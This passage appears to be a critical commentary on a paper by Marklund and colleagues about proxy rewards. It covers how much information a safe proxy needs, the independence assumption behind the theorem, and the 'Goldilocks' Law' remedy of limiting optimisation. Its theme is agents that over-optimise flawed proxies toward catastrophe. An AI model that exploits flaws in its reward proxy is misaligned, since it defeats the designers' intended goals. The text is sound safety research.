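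In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the term with σ drops out. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and one in a billion is attainable. We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest in each group has to be reasonably likely to be safe. Raising that probability from one in a million to one half takes about 9 bits per group, so a billion groups need about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes.

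That is a lot of data to get from human judgements, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for a coding agent by supposing that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But their own formula depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long its description is.

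The independence assumption matters more. Under it, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single pixel, so a proxy can be accurate for all outcomes only by covering them one by one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups with equal rewards. The factor 1/p then depends on the chance of reaching a group, which they argue can be as small as the chance of reaching a single outcome. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a broad group such as "the parcel reaches the customer by some route" is usually much easier to reach than any single course of events within it. If p is close to 1 for such groups, the factor of a billion disappears.

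The theorem shows that extreme competence leads to catastrophe when values have little structure that a proxy could capture. How much structure human values have is an open question. The theorem applies to agents that actually maximise a fixed objective, whereas Marklund and colleagues note that current systems usually stop training early and don't explicitly optimise a reward once deployed. They leave it to future work to establish when such systems are safe.

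Their main remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation do better than V₀, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. A KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies limits the optimisation, and those policies must sometimes differ in how well they turn out. They also recommend that agents keep learning what people want while acting, so that the designer doesn't have to foresee everything.

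Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good level of optimisation exists, but doesn't identify it. In the example with the faked photograph, considering about 100 outcomes is best because one in 10,000 is flawed. If one in a million were flawed, about 1,000 would be best. The designers can't work out how many outcomes to consider without knowing how common the flaws in their proxy are.
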